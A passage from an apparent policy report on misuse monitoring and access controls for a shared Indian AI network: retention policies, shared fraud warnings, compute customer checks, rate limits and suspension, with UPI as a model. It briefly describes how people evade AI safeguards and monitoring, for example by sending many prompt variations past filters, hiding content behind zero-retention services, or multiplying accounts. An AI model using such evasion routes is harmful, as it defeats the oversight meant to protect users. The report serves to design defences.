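| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Some eligible customers, for a transitional period |
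| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts, after a classifier finds suspicious activity | 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement, by default |
| Designated models from other developers on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Projects that the developer approves |
| Claude Fable on AWS | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Customers eligible for a special programme |

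The longest period in the table is not necessarily the most useful. Google starts its 90-day records only when a classifier flags possible misuse, so they would probably leave out the insurance messages. Thirty days of complete records would include them, though a slow campaign might last longer than that. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* allowed it to keep prompts and answers from designated models for up to 60 days. Google Cloud had cut this to 30 days by the end of July.

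Anthropic introduced its rule on 9 June 2026, with the release of Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attack that can be detected only with stored records, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

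Companies with confidential data often want a zero-retention contract, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved customers and makes them responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. It still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer's use of a model if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

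Zero retention can hide serious misuse. Anthropic found a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to conceal their content. The investigation began when a filter blocked a worrying request about a virus. The platform's developers also used accounts outside the zero-retention service, which gave Anthropic more to examine. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Anthropic's models through partners with zero retention.

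An Indian app that wants its data kept in India faces a similar trade-off. OpenAI offers storage there only to customers with zero retention or a related setting called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both generally keep customers' text out of OpenAI's abuse logs, so the app loses much of OpenAI's monitoring. The farmer's question may still leave the country while the model answers, because OpenAI doesn't offer processing in India.

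### When one company runs another's model

The terms for using Claude on other companies' clouds show how a developer and a host can divide monitoring. In June 2026, customers using Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days and people could review it. With previous models, the data had stayed with AWS.

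AWS, which hosts the models, has since taken over the work. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company keeps the text for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review it, because Anthropic, the developer, requires human review as a condition of access to these models. AWS doesn't pass the text to Anthropic. If a customer's settings forbid retention or review, AWS blocks the request.

This means fewer companies hold the data, but it splits the record again. Anthropic cannot compare a suspicious account on its own service with the text of requests on AWS, and AWS cannot see the text of requests on Anthropic's service. On Google Cloud, both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs. Google requires customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, according to its documentation, while Anthropic writes in its own that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could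 be true if Anthropic's tools run in Google's cloud, but a customer might reasonably ask whether they do.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a retention policy that applies wherever customers use the models, including on other companies' clouds. The company can do this because no cloud can offer Claude without Anthropic's agreement. Developers of open-weight models lack this leverage, so the rulebook for India's stack would have to require every host to monitor for misuse.

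Some customers can now keep the stored text themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text stays on machines the customer controls, and automated software looks for patterns across related requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

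Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. It was developed with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and sends alerts to the customer's own staff. This works for a bank when someone steals an employee's password, but not when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The dating-app studio, for example, would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the scheme only to eligible customers and still enforcing its policies on them. An open network with thousands of small app providers would need something closer to OpenAI's version, in which someone other than the app provider learns of a problem.

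### Three designs for a shared network

An Indian network could bring the evidence together in three ways. The table assumes that apps attach a user identifier to each request.

| Design | What the central body keeps | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that stores content | Every prompt and answer | Patterns across all apps and hosts, such as one phone number in thousands of messages | One store holds the country's questions |
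| A switch that stores only metadata | Time, app, model, host, length and user identifier | Sudden surges, stolen keys, one user active in many apps | It can't distinguish a fraudster's messages from an insurer's |
| Hosts that share warnings through a separate body | Short reports about suspected users and apps | Offenders whom at least one host has recognised | It misses patterns too faint for every host |

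Storing the content would be the most effective way to find campaigns, and it would be cheap. At UPI's volume of about 20 billion calls a month, with 8 kilobytes of text per call, a month's records would take up about 160 terabytes, which would fit on seven large hard drives before backups. The main drawbacks would be the risks to security and liberty. A breach could expose questions about illnesses, debts and politics from every app at once, and a search that finds a fraudster's phone number could also find everyone who asked about a farmers' march. This design would also be impossible with end-to-end encryption.

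Metadata would help detect misuse that changes the volume of requests. Anthropic describes a criminal group that used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks. A switch operator might notice such a theft from a sudden change in the hours, volume or models used, without reading any requests or responses. The insurance fraud would be harder to spot because 3,000 short translations in a week is normal for a real insurer. Metadata also carries a privacy risk, because a record that someone used a debt-advice app every night for a month reveals a good deal about that person even without any text. Aadhaar's rules limit central records for a similar reason.

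Shared warnings would leave the text with the hosts. In the insurance case, the process could run as follows:

1. One host notices that many messages give the same phone number, and a reviewer confirms that they look fraudulent.
2. The host sends the central body a warning with the users' identifiers, the app, the type of misuse, its severity and an expiry date. It adds the fraudster's phone number but none of the conversations.
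3. The body alerts the other hosts, which search their own recent records for the same identifiers and number.
4. Each host decides what to do from its own evidence. A warning justifies a closer look but not an automatic ban.

This helps with the split record only after a host becomes suspicious. Hosts could also report weaker suspicions, but that would quickly add innocent people to the list. Suppose 10 million people use two hosts, and 1,000 of them are fraudsters at both. Each host flags 80% of the fraudsters and 0.5% of everyone else. A list of everyone flagged by the first host would contain 800 fraudsters and about 50,000 innocent people.

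If the body listed only people whom both hosts had flagged, and the hosts made their mistakes independently, the list would shrink to 640 fraudsters and about 250 innocent people. But some of their mistakes would overlap, as they do with two similar filters. If the second host repeated 10% of the first one's false alarms, the list would contain about 5,000 innocent people. The body should therefore ask hosts to have a person check each case before reporting anyone, and should record whether two warnings are based on the same kind of evidence.

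For fraud, shared warnings are the best of the three designs, supplemented by a little metadata at the switch to catch stolen keys and surges. This combination would miss some campaigns that a central store of text would catch, but no one would have to collect the whole country's questions.

### India's shared body for payment fraud

India is already building an organisation of this kind for payments. Banks have mostly looked for fraud in their own transaction records. AMLEGALS's *Fighting Fraud with Fraud Intelligence* explains that a fraudster caught using an account at one bank has often opened five more elsewhere. These are mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money, sometimes with the account holder's knowledge. Several banks can each hold part of the evidence, as several AI hosts can.

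The Reserve Bank of India and its innovation subsidiary first worked on a prototype platform to give information to the bank sending a payment. The Indian Digital Payment Intelligence Corporation (IDPIC) has now taken over this work. Its mandate is to detect, prevent and analyse payment fraud in real time, according to a minister's answer to parliament reported in Construction World's *RBI Strengthens Framework on Unauthorised Electronic Banking Transactions*. IDPIC was set up as a not-for-profit company in October 2025 with the Reserve Bank's approval. Two public-sector banks, State Bank of India and Bank of Baroda, promoted it, according to a press release carried as ThePrint's *IDPIC Appoints K. S. Raju as MD & CEO* (2026).

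IDPIC had not yet launched its main service in May 2026. C4S Courses, a site for exam candidates, reported that the corporation would soon give bank deposits real-time risk scores, similar to credit scores, to help banks stop mule accounts. A related tool from the Reserve Bank's subsidiary, MuleHunter.AI, looks for mule accounts and was already live in 26 banks when the minister answered. IDPIC is a useful model for organising shared warnings, but its record is too short to show how well they work.

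Monitoring would also be harder for model hosts than for banks. Banks must verify their customers' identities, while a host may know only an app's key. Banks can also see the amount, sender and recipient of each payment. Victims who lose money usually complain to the bank, which can use those complaints to check whether its earlier suspicions were right. Hosts would get much less feedback, because someone deceived by a message may never learn that a model wrote it.

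An AI version of IDPIC could likewise be separate from any one company. Hosts could fund a not-for-profit body that receives warnings but neither runs models nor carries traffic. It should also exchange fraudsters' phone and account numbers with IDPIC, because money from the insurance fraud would probably pass through a mule account. The WhatsApp lead in OpenAI's investigation suggests that warnings from outside the AI industry may be among the most valuable.

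### The privacy objection

Nearly everyone whose questions a monitor stores will have done nothing wrong. Even when Anthropic examined only 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science. Ansari considers privacy a greater obstacle to monitoring individual queries than to monitoring model training, and thinks the relevant law is less developed than the technology.

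In India, the objection starts with the constitution. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017). A state measure that limits this right needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. A public switch that stored everyone's questions would be hard to justify as proportionate, particularly if shared warnings could catch many of the same offenders.

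The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 also covers private companies, although its main duties start only in May 2027 under the timetable announced in November 2025. It generally requires consent or one of a short list of other grounds. Consent extends only to the data needed for a stated purpose, and companies must normally erase data that no longer serves that purpose. A farmer who agrees to get advice about pesticide hasn't clearly agreed to let a host search the question for signs of crime.

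The Act's exemptions weaken this objection as a legal argument. Section 17 lifts most duties from any organisation, not only the police, when it processes data to prevent or detect an offence. A host could probably rely on it to look for fraud, though not for lawful behaviour that only breaks the host's own terms. The exemption also removes people's rights to see and correct their data, so an insurance agent whom a host wrongly reported might have no right under the Act to find out. The rulebook should therefore give people a right to learn of a warning once any investigation is over, and to have a mistaken one deleted.

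Defenders of monitoring usually propose pseudonyms to help protect privacy. A body that holds the network's key could give each user a code that works across apps and changes every few months, so that old records can't be linked to new ones. Cryptographic methods can let an app obtain the code without revealing the phone number to that body. Pseudonyms protect metadata and warnings fairly well, but they protect stored conversations much less, because a farmer may mention a name, a village and a bank in the text. The Act applies to any data about an identifiable person, so it would usually still cover such a record after the name was replaced with a code.

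Keeping data only briefly limits how much a thief or an official can obtain at once. The 30-day limit that several AI companies use is a reasonable starting point for text, and warnings could be kept longer because they contain less information. In India, however, Rule 8 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 appears to require companies to keep personal data and logs of its processing for at least a year, so that the government can obtain them for purposes such as national security. The rule is due to take effect with the Act's main duties. Unless the government narrows the rule, hosts may be unable to promise Indian users either zero retention or deletion after 30 days.

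The remaining safeguard is to reveal a user's identity only on a lawful order. The app provider would keep the link between the code and the phone number, so neither the hosts nor the warning body could identify a user on their own. This fails if the app provider is the criminal, as with the dating apps, so high-risk apps might have to use an independent login service. The protection also depends on the law governing these orders. Under section 69 of the Information Technology Act, a senior official can order a company to hand over or decrypt information without a judge's approval.

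Software can make a legal requirement easy to drop. Anthropic found that a consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. One component could write a dossier on any phone number, and the system's operator had removed the warrant requirement from it. The system ran on local models, so banning the account did not stop it. In India, a rulebook can't override the government's existing powers, so it would take an act of Parliament to guarantee that only a court could unmask a user.

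## Admission, limits and suspension

A host that discovers the fake insurance messages still has to stop the people sending them. Its filter won't help much because each message looks ordinary, but the host can lower the sending account's limit, demand proof of identity or close the account. Controls like these apply to members and customers rather than to text, so they also suit organisations that never read requests, such as a compute provider or a switch operator whose members encrypt their traffic.

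| Control | At the compute provider | At the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Establishes who rents the machines and who owns that company | Ties each app's or host's key to a legal entity |
| Certification before joining | Asks a host for its model's certificate before renting it machines | Tests an app or host before issuing a key |
| Volume limit | Caps processors or hours | Caps requests or tokens, across all hosts together |
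| Graded permissions | Reserves large allocations for customers it has checked more thoroughly | Opens more models, higher limits or looser filters to vetted members |
| Suspension | Stops the machines | Stops accepting the key |

A registry operator can't limit volume, because no traffic passes through it.

### What a compute provider learns from billing

The case for customer checks at this layer began with a gap in American export controls. The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to verify their customers, as banks do. They pointed out that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall an exported one.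 They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it might cost American companies business and push China to rely on its own chips.

To spare ordinary customers, the checks would apply only above a threshold of total computation. A provider can estimate this from its bills:

C = N × t × R × u

Here N is the number of processors, t the time in seconds, R the most operations each processor can do per second, and u the share of that speed the customer achieves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A processor capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 7 million hours to do that many. If all 38,000 GPUs in the IndiaAI pool were this fast, together they would need about eight days.

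A customer could stay under the threshold by splitting the work among several providers, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

A threshold designed for training does little about misuse of a finished model. If one GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second, it can write the fraudster's 3,000 messages, at about 100 tokens each, in five minutes, and the bill would not reveal it. Egan and Heim left the running of models outside their proposal. Ansari found the same gap in the AI Act's threshold, an American threshold since revoked and Britain's non-statutory code, none of which attaches duties to running a model.

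Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave compute providers four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and customers' data from theft.
- As record-keepers, they note who used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some properties of their work.
- As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

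The verifier's role has the clearest technical limit. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use billing and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Training typically keeps a large group of processors busy for weeks, while demand for answers rises and falls through the day. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently confirm which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Attestation might eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

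In an Indian stack, the securer would protect the prompts cached on a host's machines rather than the model, because an open-weight model needs no protection from theft. The enforcer could refuse to rent machines to a host whose model had no certificate, which is one of the uses Heim and colleagues suggest. This assumes that the host rents its machines. Sarvam says its Token Factory runs on GPUs bought with private investment, so it may have no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power, but the government would then have to inspect those companies directly.

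### Customer checks in American and Indian law

The US has moved slowly towards such checks, mainly for national security reasons. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed this as a proposal in a summary based on a March 2025 copy. The department later abandoned its AI diffusion rule, a wider set of chip controls. According to Kharon, the department also warned that cloud services for Chinese-headquartered AI companies might need a licence if the provider knew of links to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

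Members of Congress have tried to close the gap since at least July 2023, when a bill proposed to stop users in China and Macau from accessing controlled chips through the cloud, as Egan and Heim noted. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to let the department regulate remote access to such chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). At the time, the department did not count cloud computing as an export. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Another bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

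On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule limiting remote access from certain countries to advanced chips and servers, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These measures mostly concern who rents the chips and from where. They would do little about an Indian company that rents machines lawfully and uses them to defraud farmers.

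India has had a broader identification rule since 2022, though it was not designed for AI. The *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), from the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, require data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name, address and contact numbers, as well as its ownership, internet addresses and purpose in hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rule covers both domestic and foreign customers and has no computing threshold.

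These records would help investigators trace a fraudulent host, and the ownership details could reveal that several small customers belong to one person. But the directions don't require providers to refuse anyone, or to check later whether a customer's work matches its stated purpose. They also don't define "cloud provider", so it is unclear whether a host that sells access to models by the token counts as one.

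E2E Networks, an Indian GPU company, passes these duties down to its customers. Its *Terms of Service* require them to keep the same records about their own end users, defined to include anyone who uses the service indirectly through someone else. Read literally, this means a host renting from E2E would need the name and address of every farmer whose question reached its machines, which would defeat the purpose of giving hosts only pseudonyms. A rulebook should state that hosts must identify app providers and that app providers keep the records of individual users.

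E2E's list of prohibited activities covers fraud, malware, impersonation and other unlawful uses, but it has no rules specific to AI models. It also bans cryptocurrency mining without written approval. A provider can often recognise mining from how it uses the machines, but using a model to write fraudulent messages looks like any other use of a model.

### What IndiaAI requires for subsidised GPUs

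Customers who want the government's subsidy must also log in to IndiaAI's compute portal through a government identity service such as DigiLocker and upload documents for officials to verify. They then submit a proposal covering the project's technical approach, expected impact and estimated costs. The portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours. A committee reviews larger ones and publishes its decisions monthly.

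The eligibility criteria mostly measure status and experience. According to IndiaAI, a researcher can qualify in ways such as having an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal. The criteria for start-ups include official recognition, experience in AI, and either revenue of ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees) or funding of ₹1 crore (10 million rupees). None of the criteria concerns harmful use, so they could admit a well-cited fraudster and might exclude a careful programmer who has no publications or company.

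In an answer on its portal about security and proper use, IndiaAI lists multi-factor authentication, IP address restrictions, role-based access controls and "regular audits". The first three mainly keep outsiders from using an approved account. Audits could catch misuse by the account holder, but the answer doesn't explain what auditors look for or what happens if they find misuse. IndiaAI has a separate end-user policy, which may set conditions beyond those in the criteria and this answer.

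Automatic approval is reasonable for training, since 5,000 GPU-hours on the fast processors described above would provide less than a thousandth of the EU's computation threshold. It is much harder to justify for running a model, because at 1,000 tokens a second per GPU, the same allocation would produce 18 billion tokens, enough for 180 million short messages.

IndiaAI could ask applicants whether they will offer a model to the public, and attach extra conditions only if they will. It could require those projects to name a contact for abuse reports, run the compulsory filter and accept unannounced tests. More paperwork for every applicant would be a poor remedy. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy already replaces financial barriers with administrative ones.

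IndiaAI is well placed to enforce such conditions. Business Standard reported that, under the terms of its tender, IndiaAI pays providers for the services that approved projects use, up to the approved subsidy. It could therefore stop supporting a project without asking the provider to inspect anything. Outsiders could also help, because IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists applicants with their GPUs, provider, subsidy and project length. Someone who traced fraudulent messages to a company could check whether it received a subsidy for its GPUs.

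### Limits on requests, and how people get round them

AI companies already limit how fast each customer can send requests. A common method gives each customer a bucket that holds at most b tickets and gains r new ones a minute. Each request uses one ticket. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses further requests and usually indicates when to try again. In t minutes, the service accepts at most b + rt requests from each customer.

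The limits typically rise as a customer spends more or stays with the company longer. In Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, Ansari found a limit of 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier and 4,000 in the fourth. OpenAI's paid tiers required payments of $5 at the lowest and $1,000 at the highest. Payment is some evidence that a customer is real, but a successful fraudster can afford $1,000.

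Even the lowest of these limits allows 72,000 requests a day. The fraudster needs only 3,000 in a week, or about one every three minutes. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop many honest apps. Volume limits are better at containing a stolen key, a faulty agent that keeps repeating itself, or someone trying thousands of variations of a prompt to get past a filter.

Rate limits also depend on identity checks. Someone with 40 accounts gets 40 times the limit, and an app registered with ten hosts gets ten separate limits. The switch can hold each app to one limit by counting its requests across all hosts. To stop people from using duplicate accounts to get around the limits, app providers would have to limit each user and make such accounts hard to open. Ansari rates rate limits as fully adequate in only two of six cases, but does not rate them as inadequate against any relevant adversary.

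New apps could start with a low limit and earn a higher one through a clean record and a completed security review. This would let small developers try the network without an expensive certificate. It would also limit the damage if an app's model or instructions changed after it passed its initial test. Certification before joining can't prevent such changes, so members should have to report them and have their apps retested.

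### Vetted access to stronger models

Vetting can also give some people more freedom than the public gets. Anthropic's Mythos and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) are restricted models that allow work the companies' other models may block. A security team testing a bank's systems needs help finding ways to break in, but the text a filter checks doesn't show whether the bank agreed to the test. Checking the team's identity and purpose beforehand provides some of the missing context.

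A cloud company hosting Mythos can add its own controls to Anthropic's vetting. According to Ansari, Google Cloud customers must complete a consent step before they can use Mythos, Fable or certain other Claude models. Google's terms also include a procedure for revoking access. This lets Google withdraw a powerful model from a customer without closing the account.

Vetting an organisation doesn't identify who is using the model. An employee could misuse the access, or someone could steal the organisation's access key, so vetted users need monitoring too. Vetting also protects little if a model that is at least as capable is free to download. If an Indian host restricted a weaker model to approved security researchers, attackers would download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

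On an Indian network, vetted access would be more useful for deciding who gets looser filters. People who aren't vets might open accounts on a veterinary app, so verifying the app alone isn't enough. A veterinary council could issue digital certificates to registered vets, and the app could check a user's certificate before allowing questions about lethal doses. The host would learn only that the user was a registered vet, not which one.

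The admission process should have a route for people without a well-known employer, because independent security researchers and journalists investigating fraud also have good reasons to ask alarming questions. A sponsor or a record of responsible work could count in their favour, and they might start with a lower volume limit.

### How much suspension can do

Suspension may be the strongest control available at the switch. Once the operator stops accepting an app's key, the app can't reach any host through the network. A host acting alone can close only the app's account with that host, and the app may already have an account with another. A registry operator can also remove a member, but if other members update their copy of the list only once a day, they might keep sending requests to the removed member for up to 24 hours.

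Suspension works best when the member itself is the offender. It would suit the studio that used Claude to pose as people on its dating apps, since the whole business depended on deception. It is a poor response when a few people misuse an honest app. Suppose a farming app has 2 million users, 200 of whom use it for fraud. Suspending the app would cut off about 10,000 lawful users for each fraudster, perhaps in the middle of a pest outbreak.

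The threat of suspension is less credible against large apps, which can do the most harm. An operator can suspend an app with 500 users and hear few complaints, but suspending one that millions of farmers rely on could become a political crisis.

Suspending a host can disrupt users less than suspending an app. If another host runs the same open-weight model, the switch can redirect the suspended host's traffic to it, and users may notice only a delay. This requires enough spare capacity and a check that the replacement runs the same version. An app is harder to replace because it holds its users' accounts and conversation history. A compute provider has even less precise control, since stopping a host's machines affects every app that depends on them.

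Penalties milder than suspension would make enforcement more believable. Ansari notes that Anthropic's policy starts with slowing a customer's access, then moves to suspending and finally terminating it. On a shared network, the operator could first ask the app provider to block the users involved. If the provider didn't, the operator could stop the app from adding users or lower its limit, and suspend the app only if that failed. Refusing to block known fraudsters would be good evidence against the provider.

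Under E2E's terms, the company emails the customer after a complaint and allows 24 hours to stop the prohibited activity. It can then charge ₹5,000 or more per instance and suspend the service. If it sees a "clear and present danger", it can suspend immediately and without notice. Immediate suspension matters for AI because a single GPU producing 1,000 tokens a second could write more than 800,000 fraudulent messages in 24 hours.

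E2E also reserves the right to refuse service to anyone for any reason. That may be tolerable from one company among many, but the operator of a public network's only switch should have to give reasons for refusing service. An emergency suspension should end after a few days unless an independent panel extends it. Without these rules, an official who disliked a news app could cut it off without changing any filters.

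### Leaving the network

All of these penalties depend on members wanting to stay. Criminals and app providers that dislike the rules can run an open model themselves or use a foreign service. Heim and colleagues warned of a similar problem between countries, where AI work might move to places with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted their scheme.

How easy it is to leave depends on the model. Kimi K3's weights, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would need at least eighteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gemma 4 31B, stored the same way, takes up about 16 gigabytes and could fit on a good gaming card. The smaller model is probably good enough to write insurance messages in Marathi. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that efficient open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete, which seems right for simple fraud.

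Legitimate businesses have more to lose. The easiest loss to measure is cheap computing power. In Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*, the senior official S. Krishnan put the Indian price at around $0.65 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.50 to $3 internationally. At those prices, a company running eight GPUs all year would pay about $46,000 in India and $175,000 to $210,000 elsewhere. The loss would be smaller if it could stay with an Indian provider at the unsubsidised tender price. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the tender price averaged ₹115 an hour, about 77% more than the later subsidised rate of ₹65.

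However, most of the subsidy goes to companies that build models. App providers that receive none would need another reason to stay, such as the free tokens in one version of the Unified Intelligence Interface plan.

Public customers could give companies a stronger reason to stay in good standing. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) describes Kisan e-Mitra, a virtual assistant that helps farmers use government schemes, and Sarvam's work on Aadhaar services. If ministries and states bought such services only from members in good standing, a suspended company would lose contracts as well as access. Procurement rules could require this even before a switch existed.

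Reach is harder to value because the network hasn't been built. Members might gain users through a shared login, easy access to Bhashini's languages, or a listing in Vaishnaw's catalogue of approved applications. A new farming app might depend on these, but a foreign chatbot that already has millions of Indian users could do without them.

A business will probably stay if these benefits outweigh the burden of following the rules. This gives the operator some power over careless or greedy members, but honest ones will leave if the rules become too demanding. The operator has almost no power over a fraudster who wants neither public contracts nor a good reputation.

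Some controls can still apply to people who leave an AI network. CERT-In's identification rule covers Indian cloud providers whether or not their customers belong to a network, so the provider should have a name and address for a fraudster who rents machines in India. Basic customer checks therefore belong in law, with the rulebook adding stricter conditions for members. Neither the law nor the rulebook would reach a fraudster using a gaming computer at home. The police would have to find that person through the phone number in the messages or the bank account that receives the money.

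## Rule-setting in UPI and what carries over to AI

Someone who runs a model at home to write fraudulent messages doesn't need an AI network, but does need a bank account to receive the farmers' money. Banks are much harder to avoid than model hosts, and UPI's rules take advantage of this. UPI has grown to 703 banks, according to Telangana Today's *UPI transactions surge 13,000-fold to 24,162 crore in FY26* (2026), and NPCI writes the rules for all of them. Some of UPI's methods would also work on an AI network, but others depend on features of a payment that a question to a model lacks.

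### One payment, party by party

Suppose the cotton farmer owes a neighbour ₹1,500 for the hire of a sprayer. Both use payment apps from companies that aren't banks, such as PhonePe and Google Pay. These companies can't connect to UPI themselves, so each joins through a sponsoring bank, which need not be the bank where the farmer or the neighbour keeps money. NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines*, an early version of the rulebook, describes how such a payment works:

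1. The farmer enters the neighbour's UPI ID and the amount, then approves the payment with a PIN. The app's sponsoring bank sends the request to NPCI's switch.
2. The switch asks the neighbour's sponsoring bank which account belongs to that ID.
3. The switch tells the farmer's own bank to take out ₹1,500. The bank checks the PIN, debits the account and confirms.
4. The switch tells the neighbour's bank to add ₹1,500, and that bank confirms too.
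5. The switch reports the result, and the app shows it to the farmer.

NPCI publishes a list of duties for itself, the sponsoring bank and the app. Google Pay's *Roles and Responsibilities of NPCI, PSP and TPAP in UPI* repeats the list almost word for word. The table adds the other two parties and the nearest equivalents in an AI network.

| Party | Main duties in UPI | Nearest equivalent for AI |
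|---|---|---|
| Payment app | Keeps its systems secure, follows the rules of NPCI and its sponsor, submits to audits, takes complaints first | App provider |
| Sponsoring bank | Registers users and checks who they are, makes sure the app is secure and audited, handles complaints | None yet |
| Customer's bank | Checks the PIN and moves the money | Model host |
| NPCI | Runs the switch, writes the rules, approves members, may audit them and demand records | Switch operator |
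| Reserve Bank | Regulates the banks, oversees NPCI, may audit banks and apps | None yet |

NPCI issued the guidelines under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act, 2007, and they bind every member. NPCI can fine a bank, suspend it or expel it, but must give its reasons in writing. A bank that can't fix a breach within 30 days can avoid suspension by starting the repair in that time and finishing within 60 days of the notice. If NPCI thinks a breach is beyond repair, it can cut the bank off at once and hold a hearing within 30 days.

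An AI switch operator could adopt this procedure almost unchanged. However, another clause in the same guidelines lets NPCI expel a sponsoring bank "at its sole discretion for any other reason whatsoever". That clause greatly weakens the right to reasons and a hearing, and an AI rulebook should leave it out.

### Where a complaint goes

If the farmer's ₹1,500 leaves the account but never reaches the neighbour, the farmer selects the payment in the app and complains there. Under NPCI's *UPI Dispute Redressal Mechanism*, an unresolved complaint then goes to the app's sponsoring bank, then to the farmer's own bank, then to NPCI. The farmer can approach an ombudsman, an independent official who settles disputes between customers and financial companies, only after trying all four.

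An AI network could use a similar order, starting with the app provider because it has the conversation and knows the user. Each stage would need a short deadline, since a farmer whose crop is dying can't wait for four organisations to reply in turn.

Complaints about AI would also need a shared reference number. Every UPI payment has one, so the app, the banks and NPCI can all find the same transaction. An AI host that receives a complaint about a wrong dose may be unable to find the AI's answer, or may have deleted it. NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, wants payments by AI agents to leave a record of the user's instructions and consent, according to The Next Web's *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (2026).

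UPI's procedure also assumes that the person complaining is a customer. A farmer who receives a fake insurance message may never have used the app that wrote it and has no way to tell which app that was. An AI network would therefore need a public place to report messages and phone numbers, probably run by the body that shares warnings between hosts. (Who compensates the farmer is a separate question.)

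### The PIN software inside every app

The farmer types the PIN while using the payment app, but the app's own code never handles it. NPCI supplies a piece of software called the Common Library, which an app must contain if its sponsor and the customer's bank are different. It protects the PIN as follows:

1. When the farmer approves a payment, the app opens the library, and the farmer enters the PIN there.
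2. The library encrypts the PIN with NPCI's public key. The app and its sponsoring bank pass on the encrypted PIN but can't read it.
3. NPCI decrypts the PIN with its private key, encrypts it again with the public key of the farmer's bank, and sends it on.
4. The bank decrypts it inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, and checks it.

Oracle's *India Unified Payments Interface-UPI*, a manual for banking software, also describes certified NPCI libraries that encrypt the PIN as it is entered. A start-up can therefore build a payment app without asking anyone to trust it with PINs. Users still have to trust NPCI, whose switch briefly handles the readable PIN in the third step.

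Under the early guidelines, the sponsoring bank is fully liable if someone compromises the library in its app, even though NPCI wrote the code. This encourages banks to install updates promptly, but it weakens NPCI's incentive to find flaws. An AI rulebook should therefore make whoever writes a compulsory component share the liability for it.

An AI network could use such a component to identify users. It could send the farmer's phone number to an independent login service, which would check it and return a signed pseudonym for the host. If hosts rejected requests without one, an app provider would find it harder to invent users or to present one fraudster as many people.

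Putting a compulsory filter inside the app would work less well. An app gains nothing by leaving out the PIN library, because the farmer's bank will refuse the payment. But a dishonest app provider could give the filter a harmless question and send the host a different one. Hosts could accept only text that the filter had checked and signed, but apps often add instructions, earlier conversation and documents on their own servers after the question leaves the phone, and the signature wouldn't cover these additions. The app provider also needs to read the question to do its job, but doesn't need to see the PIN.

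### Limits on queries to the switch

Apps send UPI's switch many requests that move no money. They ask for a customer's balance, for a list of accounts, or whether a payment has gone through. NPCI tightened its rules on these requests after repeated outages, according to Outlook Money's *NPCI tightens UPI API rules from August 1 after repeated outages*. From August 2025, it imposed these limits:

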